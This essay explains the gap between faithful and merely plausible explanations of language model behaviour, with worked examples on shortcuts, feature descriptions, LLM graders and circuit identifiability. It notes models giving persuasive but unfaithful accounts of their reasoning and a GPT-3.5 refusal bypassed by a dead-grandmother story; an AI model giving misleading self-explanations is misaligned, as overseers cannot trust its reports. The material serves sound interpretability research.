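# Separating faithful from plausible explanations before scaling interpretability to large models

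## What makes an explanation faithful, and what makes it plausible

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. A model learns the rules for this arithmetic from examples instead of getting them from engineers, and the finished model contains millions or billions of unlabeled numbers. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model gave a particular output. An explanation might be a few highlighted words in the input or a paragraph of reasons. Developers use explanations to look for faults, and users rely on them when deciding whether to trust an answer.

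An explanation can read well and still be wrong about the model. The usual terms for this distinction, faithfulness and plausibility, come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on natural language processing (NLP). Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what produced the model's output or internal state. Plausibility is the degree to which the explanation convinces its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Terms vary a lot between papers. "Persuasiveness" usually means plausibility, and "fidelity" usually means faithfulness. Many papers evaluate one of the two without specifying which.

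### A classifier that goes by the director's name

Suppose a small model labels film reviews "positive" or "negative" but relies on the director's name. Given the sentence "Spielberg's new film is warm and beautifully shot", it answers "positive", with an explanation that names the words "warm" and "beautifully". The explanation is plausible because most readers would accept it, but it is unfaithful because the model relied on Spielberg's name instead. If someone replaces the two words of praise with neutral ones, the answer stays "positive", but if someone replaces Spielberg with an unknown director, it changes to "negative".

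The example is invented, but it closely resembles a real one. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a very simple classifier to 10,662 sentences from film reviews. The classifier gives each word in its vocabulary one weight and adds up the weights of the words it finds, so anyone can look up which words drive its predictions. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" had large positive weights, and so did "spielberg". The name expresses no approval, but Spielberg's films have tended to get good reviews, and the classifier learned the association. Researchers call this kind of dependence a spurious correlation, or a shortcut.

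Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, deliberately produced the effect in a classifier based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They inserted one actor's name into positive training reviews and another's into negative ones, changing only about 0.3% of the training set. On negative test reviews, accuracy fell from 70% with the original actor's name to 33% with the "good" actor's name. On positive reviews, it fell from 84% to 54% with the "bad" actor's name.

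For the Spielberg review, the two properties can combine in four ways:

| | Plausible | Not plausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "Positive, because the review names Spielberg, and most training reviews that named him were positive." | A printout of every weight in the classifier |
| **Not faithful** | "Positive, because of 'warm' and 'beautifully'." | "Positive, because of 'is' and 'and'." |

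The printout example comes from *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods. The survey's example of the opposite extreme is to ask people which words they would have relied on and present their answers as the explanation of the model. People would find this explanation convincing, but it would have no connection to the model.

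Plausibility depends on who is reading. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a graph that traces relevance scores through a network's layers, which may satisfy a developer but mean nothing to anyone else. The explanation that cites Spielberg's name is probably more convincing to readers who have heard of shortcuts than to those who haven't.

A reader who sees an implausible explanation, such as "because of 'is' and 'and'", cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong or the classifier relies on those words. Models do sometimes pick up on uninformative words when the training data rewards it. Asking more readers would not settle the matter, because readers rate how plausible an explanation is. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and would not need one.

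### Accuracy, and faithfulness to a source

A faithful explanation describes how the model reached its answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a classifier labels a scathing review of a Spielberg film "positive" because the review names Spielberg. An explanation that cites the name is faithful even though the label is wrong, and it is what a developer would want to know. Jacovi and Goldberg require that a method account for a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. They therefore want to exclude human-supplied correct answers from tests of faithfulness, because such answers record what the model should have done.

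In older work on summaries and other generated text, an output is called faithful if the source document supports it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, observe that many researchers confuse this faithfulness to the input with faithfulness to the model's own decision process. In the Spielberg example, the review supports the claim "The reviewer calls the film warm", so the claim is faithful to the input, but the word "warm" may not have affected the model's answer.

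This confusion also affects how faithfulness is measured. In one of the evaluations that Wang and colleagues list under faithfulness, people sort a model's worked answers by hand. They label a response "faithful" if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and "unfaithful" if the answer is correct but the reasoning is not. This checks only what the model wrote, so if a model reached its answer some other way and then wrote a flawless argument for it, the response would still be labeled "faithful".

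### The parts of a language model

Explanations of larger models refer to parts that a table of word weights does not have. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through successive layers, which are blocks of computation with their own weights. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token.

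In the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share, a layer does not overwrite the list it receives. It adds something to it. The running total for each token, from the bottom of the stack to the top, is the residual stream. Eshuijs and colleagues write the step from one layer to the next (leaving out some details) as

$x^{l+1} = x^l + a^l + m^l$

where $x^l$ is the running total that enters layer $l$, $a^l$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, and $m^l$ is the contribution of its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's. An MLP works on each token separately, and researchers often compare it to a lookup table for knowledge. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final token into a score for every token that might come next.

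Eshuijs and colleagues located where in GPT-2 the actor's name affects the classifier's output. MLPs, mainly the one in the first layer, add information about the name to the residual stream at the name's tokens. A few attention heads in the late layers, chiefly head 2 of layer 11, then move that information to the final token, where it shifts the score towards one label. Ablation means switching off a component to see what changes in the output. When the researchers ablated heads that respond to the shortcut, the names lost much of their effect, and the classifier otherwise worked much as before.

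They also measured how complete their account was. They ran the model on reviews that contained a neutral name and copied in, along the route they had identified, the activations that the "bad" actor's name produces. If the route had been the whole mechanism, accuracy would have shifted as much as it does when the actor's name is actually in the text. It shifted 57% as much on positive reviews and 69% as much on negative ones.

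So their explanation is faithful to a considerable degree but not completely, which is probably the best we can expect. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input that exposes a gap between it and the model. They consider it unproductive to keep proving method after method "not faithful" in this way. They would prefer a scale of faithfulness, on which a method could be faithful enough to be useful for one model and task, or for one region of inputs, but not for others. They listed the assumptions on which existing tests rest but left open how to build such a scale.

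### Four kinds of explanation

The highlight, the oldest of the kinds of explanation that matter here, marks the input words that counted most towards the output. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes the common form as one importance score per token. Some methods get the score by deleting or masking the token and measuring how much the output changes. Others compute gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a very small change in the numbers that represent the token. For the Spielberg review, a highlight might put "warm" and "beautifully" in yellow. Different methods often produce different highlights for the same input, and readers can't tell which to believe from how the highlights look.

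Some designers have tried to make highlights faithful by construction by splitting the model into a selector, which picks out words, and a predictor, which sees only those words. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes how this can fail, using an invented review by someone disappointed that a film about the history of Iran was so short. The selector can base its label on "Iran" but pass on only "disappointed", if that word will lead the predictor to the same label. The highlight then accurately shows what the predictor saw, but misleads readers about the decision because it leaves out "Iran".

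They also trained a separate classifier to guess such models' decisions from only the positions of the highlighted words. On a set of news articles with four topics, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. They concede that this does not prove the predictors used the positions, but nothing in the design rules it out.

A self-explanation is a model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to predict from a product review ("expensive but of high quality and very useful") whether the customer will buy. The model may list the words that mattered, or describe a change to the review that would have changed its prediction. Or it may write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps before the answer: "expensive" is negative,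 "high quality" and "very useful" are positive, the positives outweigh the negative, so the customer buys.

A list of important words in a self-explanation can look exactly like a highlight, but the model generates the list as it generates any other text, and nobody has measured how the words affected its output. A language model that judges a review to be more positive when it mentions Spielberg could easily write that the reviewer "calls the film warm and beautifully shot" and leave the name out.

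Some explanations describe features inside the model. An activation is hard to read because its individual numbers seldom represent anything nameable. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature, which a person or another language model then describes, usually by looking at texts in which it is strongly active.

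*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) mentions a feature of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 described as "ends in 91". The feature was active while the model read an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. A code-running tool that the researchers had rigged then returned 492, but the model still reported 491. Descriptions can also take a stricter form. *UNMASK* (2026) describes features of a review classifier as small tests that a computer can run, such as whether the text contains "entertaining", "outstanding" or "enjoyable".

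A good description may also miss what matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) examined which words a trained network represents similarly and found "Spielberg" among genuine words of praise. A feature described as "praise for a film" might well be active on the name, and few readers would suspect this from the description.

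Some methods describe activations in text instead of using a set of features. A language model called the activation verbalizer describes an activation from another model in ordinary English. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a growing family of such methods, most of which work on the residual stream. Natural language autoencoders add a second model that rebuilds the activation from the text. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the English replaces an SAE's features, so no one has to attach labels later. Each text describes a small unit, which in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is the activation at a single token in layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, an openly available model.

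Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. They took the activation at the line break, before the model had written the second line, and translated it into text. The text mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme the model later used to end the couplet.

A description can be right about an activation and still not explain the output, because models carry information that they do not use. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models encoded grammatical tense and number although neither was relevant to the task. Similarly, a description of an activation as containing praise for the film's warmth may be correct, but the classifier may still be basing its output on the name.

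### What scaling a method involves

Scaling an explanation method means, first, running it on larger models. Wang and Culotta's classifier could be explained directly from its weights. A cut-off on weight size left 366 words from the film reviews, few enough for people to go through. Explaining GPT-2 already required searching through attention heads and MLPs. Outsiders can't use some tools at all on the largest models. Agarwal and colleagues consider gradient-based checks nearly impossible on models with billions of weights, which the owners often keep private.

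The number of things to explain grows as well. Every token has an activation at every layer, and every feature of an SAE needs its own description. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test, they sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and generated a text for each one.

People cannot read all of this, so language models do much of the grading. In the same study, two of the researchers marked 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time. But they were judging only whether an explanation mentions being tested, and a grader can get that right even when the explanation is wrong about the model. To find false statements in the explanations, the researchers had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, pick out the claims it could check and compare them with the input. An explanation of the Spielberg review that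 cited "warm" and "beautifully" would pass this check because both words are in the review.

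## Why the two should be separated before methods are scaled up

A grader that accepts "positive, because of 'warm' and 'beautifully'" for the Spielberg review makes one mistake, and a patient reader can catch it by changing the director's name. If the same grader screens the descriptions of a million features, nobody will repeat its work by hand. This is the main reason for learning to tell faithful explanations from merely plausible ones while a method is still small. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

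1. People choose explanation methods, and individual explanations, by their scores.
2. The scores reward plausibility, whether or not the explanation is faithful.
3. Scaling up adds rounds of selection and removes most of the checking by people.
4. Scaling up therefore multiplies convincing errors.

Any of the premises could be false. For instance, if the scores closely matched faithfulness, choosing methods by score would be a good way to find faithful ones, and scaling up would do little harm.

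### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a method produces 1,000 explanations, of which 200 are faithful. A grader reads each one and accepts or rejects it. It accepts 90% of the faithful explanations and 60% of the others, because many of the others read just as well. That makes 180 faithful and 480 unfaithful explanations, or 660 in all, and the share of accepted explanations that are faithful is

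$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{accepted}) = \dfrac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 27\%$

The grader helps somewhat, since 27% of the explanations it accepts are faithful, compared with 20% of all explanations. But the method's score is the acceptance rate, 66%, and nobody can calculate the 27% from that alone.

With a million features and the same rates, the grader accepts 660,000 explanations, 480,000 of them unfaithful. The faithful share is still 27%, so a person who relies on one accepted explanation runs the same risk as before. But a team that could test a good part of 660 explanations by experiment could not do the same for 660,000. The score also looks more reliable, because its margin of error falls from about three percentage points with 1,000 explanations to about a tenth of a point with a million. The larger sample does not make the score a better measure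 of faithfulness.

Running the same grader again doesn't help separate faithful descriptions from those that are only plausible. It may accept the same 660,000 descriptions again. If its verdicts vary by chance, averaging them gives a steadier estimate of how convincing each description is.

Using several graders would help if they made their mistakes independently. The odds that an explanation is faithful start at 1 to 4, and each independent acceptance multiplies them by 1.5, because a grader accepts 90% of faithful explanations and 60% of unfaithful ones. A second grader would raise the faithful share of accepted explanations to 36%. Raising it above 90% would take nine graders, and requiring acceptance from all nine would reject about three in five of the faithful explanations.

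Language models used as judges are far from independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges (five small open models with two prompts each) pick the better of two responses. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, the panel carries about as much information as

$n_{\text{eff}} = \dfrac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$

independent judges. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time but were worth only 1.4 judges between them, because they tended to fail on the same items. Mixing strong and weak models helped. Six leading models were worth 1.9 judges, and adding five small ones raised this to 3.8.

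In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth only about 2.2 independent judges when deciding how one sentence relates to another. By the same formula, no number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

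Both studies used tasks with known answers, so graders of explanations may share fewer or more errors than these studies found. More seems more likely to me, because a well-written false explanation gives every grader the same reason to accept it.

### Choosing by score

The premise that people choose by score is easiest to defend for language models themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The model therefore learns to write explanations partly through selection by human approval.

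Scores only partly determine which explanation methods people use. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for language models, lists about a dozen scores that researchers use to compare them, but computation and ease of use matter too. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that the older highlighting methods take too much computation for models with hundreds of billions of weights, and that analysing a model's internal mechanisms takes expertise that few users have. Self-explanations avoid both problems, so even people who ignore the scores have reasons to choose fluent text.

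### What the scores reward

Agarwal and colleagues argue that self-explanations are "plausible by default". Language models learn from trillions of tokens of human writing, so they produce the kind of reasons a person would give. Agarwal and colleagues also regard RLHF as effectively optimizing for plausibility, because it rewards answers that seem coherent to the person judging them. They add that most evaluations of self-explanations measure plausibility too.

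Their paper is a review with no new experiments, and its argument explains why self-explanations sound right but does not show that they are wrong. The argument applies to any method in which a language model writes the explanation, including feature descriptions and activation verbalizers, but not to highlights computed from gradients.

They illustrate the danger with an imaginary model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation cites the white blood cell count and hormone levels, and the doctor accepts the prediction because those factors make medical sense. In fact, the model relied on the day of the week of the appointment. They also give a real example from GPT-3.5, which refused to explain how to make napalm and listed "produce" and "napalm" as the important words. When the request was put inside a story about a dead grandmother, the model complied, although both words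 were still there. This suggests that the two words were not the whole reason for the refusal, but the story may have outweighed them.

Scores called "faithfulness" can also reward plausibility. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) includes a prompt for a language model that grades explanations from 0 to 10. According to the prompt, faithfulness is about matching the model's behaviour, not "writing a persuasive story". Yet up to 4 of the 10 points are for "mechanistic plausibility", which means describing a plausible internal reason for the output. An explanation of the Spielberg review that cites "warm" and "beautifully" could earn all 4 of those points.

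Graders also miss what an explanation leaves out. In *C2-Faith* (2026), GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini judged chains of thought with some steps removed. All three overrated the incomplete chains relative to a GPT-4.1 grader that could see the missing steps. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) discusses several studies of language models as judges and finds that none examined whether the judges' explanations for their verdicts were faithful. Some studies checked only whether those explanations were coherent or consistent.

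The most detailed evidence on how explanations affect a judge concerns a related question, whether an answer is correct. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. They varied only the explanation that came with the answer. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when there was no explanation, 29.7% when there was an ordinary justification and 28.6% when there was a chain of thought. Deliberately persuasive arguments, written with 41 different techniques, misled the judges no more than the ordinary justifications did.

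The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, which hides most of the problem. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's leniency from its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Leniency clearly increased, while that ability did not clearly change on average. Text without any specific content made the judges slightly stricter, so the effect seems to depend on reasons that fit the answer. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not get worse at rejecting wrong answers in the main test, although Luna did on a separate set of questions.

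If the invented grader became more lenient by the average amount Cai and colleagues measured for ordinary justifications, it would accept about 95% of the faithful explanations and 74% of the others. The score would rise from 66% to 78%, but the share of accepted explanations that are faithful would fall from 27% to 24%.

### The ethical case against pursuing plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg object to plausibility as a goal even apart from its effect on scores. People explain things for several purposes, such as teaching, checking someone's understanding, assigning blame, or persuading. Someone who asks why a model gave an answer wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. A system designed to be plausible is designed to persuade, which conflicts with the user's goal.

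The conflict matters most when the model is wrong. In Jacovi and Goldberg's Iran example, training a selector to imitate the words that people highlight pushes it to leave out "Iran", because people avoid giving a country's name as a reason for a negative label. The user then sees what looks like an innocent mistake about the word "disappointed" instead of the model's prejudice. Jacovi and Goldberg compare the difference to that between an honest mistake and a lie, and conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue.

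The comparison doesn't require the selector to intend anything, since training is enough to produce the misleading highlight. The objection also doesn't rule out explanations that happen to be convincing. In their view, a method should show the steps the model took and let users decide whether those steps are plausible.

### What scale adds and removes

Scaling up adds a selection effect because text is easy to generate. Suppose a language model writes five descriptions of a feature and the pipeline keeps one that the grader accepts. If all five are unfaithful and each has an independent 60% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.4^5$, or 99%. These numbers are again invented, and drafts from one model would not be independent, but acceptance is still weaker evidence of faithfulness when the pipeline tries more drafts.

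There is better evidence that language models are replacing people in evaluating explanations. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes language-model judges as a practical substitute for costly human studies. It measures faithfulness by having a language model read an input, an output and an explanation, and then predict what the explained model will do in new situations. Earlier studies had people make these predictions.

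Having a model make the predictions does not obviously weaken the test, because the predictions are still compared with what the explained model does. But a capable grader may predict correctly from its own general knowledge, without using the explanation. The most important question is whether the check involves the model being explained. Wang and Culotta could look up the weight of "spielberg" in their classifier, whereas a grader that reads only the text of an explanation has no similar evidence to check it against.

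Such checks get harder as models grow. Palikhe and colleagues note that many methods must run the model repeatedly, which makes explaining single tokens or layers impractical in models with hundreds of billions of weights. There is also usually no correct explanation to compare with, and the words people have highlighted for existing benchmarks can't substitute for one.

### LIME at four model sizes

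*The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to test how both properties change as models grow. LIME highlights parts of an input by fitting a simple model to the large model's predictions near that input and using the simple model's weights as importance scores. Heyen and colleagues applied it to four versions of the text classifier DeBERTaV3, with 22 million to 304 million parameters, and explained 100 examples from each of three datasets.

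The faithfulness score, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the model's confidence when the words highlighted by the explanation are deleted. The plausibility score is the number of words that both the explanation and people highlighted, divided by the number that at least one of them highlighted.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, smallest to largest model | Overlap with people, smallest to largest model |
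|---|---|---|
| MNLI (how two sentences relate) | 0.785 to 0.823 | no human highlights |
| e-SNLI (how two sentences relate) | 0.726 to 0.778 | 0.282 to 0.256 |
| CoS-e (common-sense questions) | 0.304 to 0.391 | 0.233 to 0.230 |

Comprehensiveness was highest for the largest model on all three datasets, though the gap was large compared with the standard errors of about 0.02 only on CoS-e. Overlap with human explanations barely changed with model size. The two scores clearly measure different things, and someone who looked only at overlap would have concluded that size made no difference.

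The flat overlap doesn't imply that LIME's explanations fail to match the models' internal processes, although Heyen and colleagues read it that way. A larger model may rely on words that people would not highlight, and a faithful highlight would then have low overlap. They noticed that their reading contradicts their comprehensiveness results, and raised doubts about comprehensiveness too. If two sentences are unrelated, deleting the important words usually leaves them unrelated, so the score is low even when the highlight is right. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the study is now mainly of historical interest.

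### Objections

If plausibility and faithfulness are correlated, choosing plausible explanations would also tend to choose faithful ones. The worked example already assumes that the grader accepts faithful explanations more often, and the result is still only 27%. A much stronger correlation would solve the problem, but to measure the correlation, researchers need a faithfulness test that does not depend on plausibility. They would also need to measure it again after selecting for plausibility, because a method tuned to the grader can score higher without becoming more faithful.

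Explanations may also become more faithful by themselves as models improve, and some studies of self-explanations have looked at faithfulness by model size. Suppose that in the example a larger model doubles the number of faithful explanations to 400. The grader then accepts 720 of the 1,000, and half of those are faithful. Suppose instead that the number stays at 200 but the unfaithful explanations become a little more convincing, so that 67.5% of them pass. The grader again accepts 720, but only a quarter of those are faithful. Because the score is the same in both cases, we can't use it to tell whether explanations have become more faithful.

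Herrewijnen and colleagues propose also judging self-explanations by whether they are actionable, meaning that they help people make better decisions. For example, a model could give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses, and the doctor could weigh the arguments and choose without knowing how the model produced them. Researchers could measure this by comparing people's decisions with and without the explanations. The opinion paper reports no experiments. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the proposal partly because faithfulness is hard to test, since language models can change their answers when someone removes a comma, or keep the same answer after someone removes the words that should matter.

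For some purposes this is reasonable. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for the value of 5! and is better served by $5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1$ than by an account of how the model retrieved 120. But a developer who wants to repair the review classifier needs to know about "Spielberg", and retraining it on "warm" would waste effort. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and call actionability a complement to faithfulness.

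The hardest objection to answer is that separation and scaling could proceed together. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions that developers can build into training. The importance scores must predict the effects of chosen interventions within a specified tolerance, and the interventions must be valid. Masking words is valid if the model was trained on masked text, so that its response to a missing word is not just a response to unfamiliar input. A model that meets both conditions can be tested for faithfulness from the start, at least for those interventions.

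This weakens the case for making all scaling wait. Sun gives another reason not to insist on a strict order: conclusions about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models, so a method that passes on a small model must be retested on a large one. Faithfulness does have to be tested before anyone uses the scores to choose between methods or explanations, but the test need not cover every explanation. In the example, a reliable intervention test on a random sample of 1,000 of the 660,000 accepted descriptions would estimate the faithful share at 27%, plus or minus three points.

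## Deciding what an explanation has to be true of

Before anyone can test a sample of explanations, they have to decide what each one has to be true of. Suppose an activation verbalizer is given one of the classifier's activations for the Spielberg review and returns "Praise for the film's warmth." This could be a claim about the review, the activation, or how the classifier reached its answer.

| Subject of the claim | The claim in full | Evidence that could settle it |
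|---|---|---|
| The input | The review praises the film's warmth. | Reading the review |
| The activation | The activation carries the information that the review praises the film's warmth. | Telling from activations alone, on new and closely matched reviews, which ones praise the film's warmth |
| The process | The praise for the film's warmth led the classifier to answer "positive". | Changing the praise, or the activations that carry it, and checking whether the output changes |

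In the Spielberg example, the claim about the input is true, the claim about the activation may be true, and the claim about the process is false because the classifier relied on the name.

The division comes from *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, which places a model's plans and intentions among the claims about process. The paper also gives the rule that evidence settles a claim only if the claim holds in every computation that could have produced the same evidence. For example, two classifiers might label the same review "positive", one because of "warm" and the other because of "Spielberg". The review and the answer are identical in both cases, so rereading them can't show which classifier produced the answer.

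A claim can be true of the input and false of the activation, because an activation may not keep every detail of the text. The reverse also happens. If a classifier misreads a sarcastic review, its activation may represent praise that the reviewer didn't intend. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a rabbit represented in an activation, although there was no rabbit in the line of verse the model had processed. Checking the explanation against the input would have counted the rabbit as an error.

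To test claims about activations, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, or at least something correlated with it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a common failure of interpretability research, in which someone shows that a probe can read a concept from a network and reports that the network computes it.

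An explanation can help users make better decisions even if none of the three claims is true of it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with more sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

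### Three assumptions behind faithfulness tests

Without a correct explanation to compare with, researchers test claims about process by looking for properties they think a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg found that these tests rest on three assumptions, which they state but do not defend.

The **model assumption** is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If this is true, a method that gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions must be unfaithful. Researchers have used this to argue against explanation methods by training a second model that copies the first one's predictions but yields different explanations. The assumption also supports a test called fidelity. If the explanation is itself a small model, such as a list of rules, researchers count how often its predictions match those of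 the original. For other explanations, a reader uses the explanation to predict the model's output, as in the tests already described.

The **prediction assumption** holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives very different explanations for two nearly identical inputs that get the same output. One test adds a constant to every input value and checks whether the explanation changes while the decision stays the same. This is easier with images than with text, because a word can't be changed by a very small amount. A single bad pair of inputs can refute a method, but confirming that it is faithful would require checking a huge number of pairs.

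The **linearity assumption** is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Explanations that highlight input words depend on it, as do tests that delete the highlighted words and check whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg say that criticism of the assumption is justified and that they do not necessarily endorse it.

The model assumption is the most questionable of the three, because it takes identical behaviour to mean an identical process. Two programs can sort every list correctly using different algorithms, so faithful explanations of them would differ. Under the model assumption, an explanation method that correctly distinguished them would count as unfaithful.

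### Objections from work on language models

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of the three assumptions holds for language models that explain themselves. They object to the model assumption because a model can give different answers and different self-explanations for the same input on different runs. They conclude that a single run is not definitive evidence about faithfulness.

This objection is the easiest to answer. Much of the variation arises because the model picks each token at random, weighted by the scores it assigns, so researchers can compare those scores or look at many runs instead of one. They can then make a claim about how often the model behaves in a certain way, which is weaker than a claim about one answer but still testable.

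They also reject the prediction assumption. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, so inputs that look nearly identical to a person may not be similar for the model. Asking for an explanation also changes the input, and studies they cite found that this can affect how accurately a model answers.

This is especially important for self-explanations. Suppose a model labels a review "positive" when asked only for a label, but "negative" when asked for a label and reasons. The reasons might accurately describe how the model reached the second answer and still explain nothing about the first. Asking for reasons only after the model has answered avoids changing the answer, but the model then produces the reasons in a later computation, which may not have access to what happened in the earlier one. A claim about process therefore has to specify the prompt and the answer it is about.

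The objection to the linearity assumption is that a model may rely on knowledge stored in its weights instead of the input. This could explain why a model can give the same answer after the words that should matter are removed, and why models answer questions that lack the necessary information. Deleting words can also make the text so unnatural that the model refuses to answer.

Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer can be evidence against the explanation rather than the test. If an explanation cites "warm" and the answer stays the same without it, perhaps the word never mattered. But if the review names a famous film, the model may have learned in training that critics liked it, and either that information or the word "warm" may be enough for the answer "positive". Deleting "warm" then changes nothing, even if the word contributed. Philosophers call it overdetermination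 when several causes are each sufficient.

### A small logic circuit

An explanation is identifiable if only one candidate passes the test. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions can together determine its parameters uniquely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of how overdetermination can make an explanation non-identifiable.

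A network receives an input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts copy it, so $A = X$ and $B = X$. The output is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

$Y = A \lor B$

If two parts of a review classifier, $A$ and $B$, both detect praise, we still need to find out which of them produces the output. A candidate explanation is a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's parts that supposedly produces the output. The usual test sets everything outside the circuit to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same.

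The circuit {A} passes because when $B$ is set to 0, the output is $A$, which equals $X$. {B} passes for the same reason, and {A, B} also passes. Only the empty circuit fails, since its output is always 0. The explanations "A does it", "B does it" and "both do it" therefore all get perfect scores.

Preferring the smallest circuit removes {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B}. The two parts are interchangeable, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them. Preferring the smallest circuit also discards the only candidate that describes the whole mechanism, as a second kind of test reveals. This time, someone forces $A$ to a value that differs from the input and compares the network's output with the output that each circuit predicts:

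| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 1, A forced to 0 | X = 0, A forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Circuit {A}** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Circuit {B}** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Circuit {A, B}** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Empty circuit** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only {A, B} now matches the network in every column. Three circuits were correct when the claim was "this part is enough to produce the output". The network is the same, but the claim is now "this circuit predicts what happens when someone changes a part".

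### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such ties in trained networks small enough that they could list every possible circuit. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each, where a neuron is one number in an activation. The explanation they looked for was a combination of simpler logic gates, together with the place where the network computes each gate.

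They tried both of the usual ways of finding such an explanation. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its neurons as gates. With this method, they found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 interpretations in all.

The other way starts with an algorithm and searches for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. To test a match, the researcher performs an interchange intervention, which means running the network on one input, saving the values of some neurons, and inserting them while the network processes another input. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives a prediction of the network's output, and the share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR, and both achieved perfect accuracy,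 with a total of 159 different placements of their steps in the network.

Larger networks had more ties. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts with algorithms. None of the networks had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

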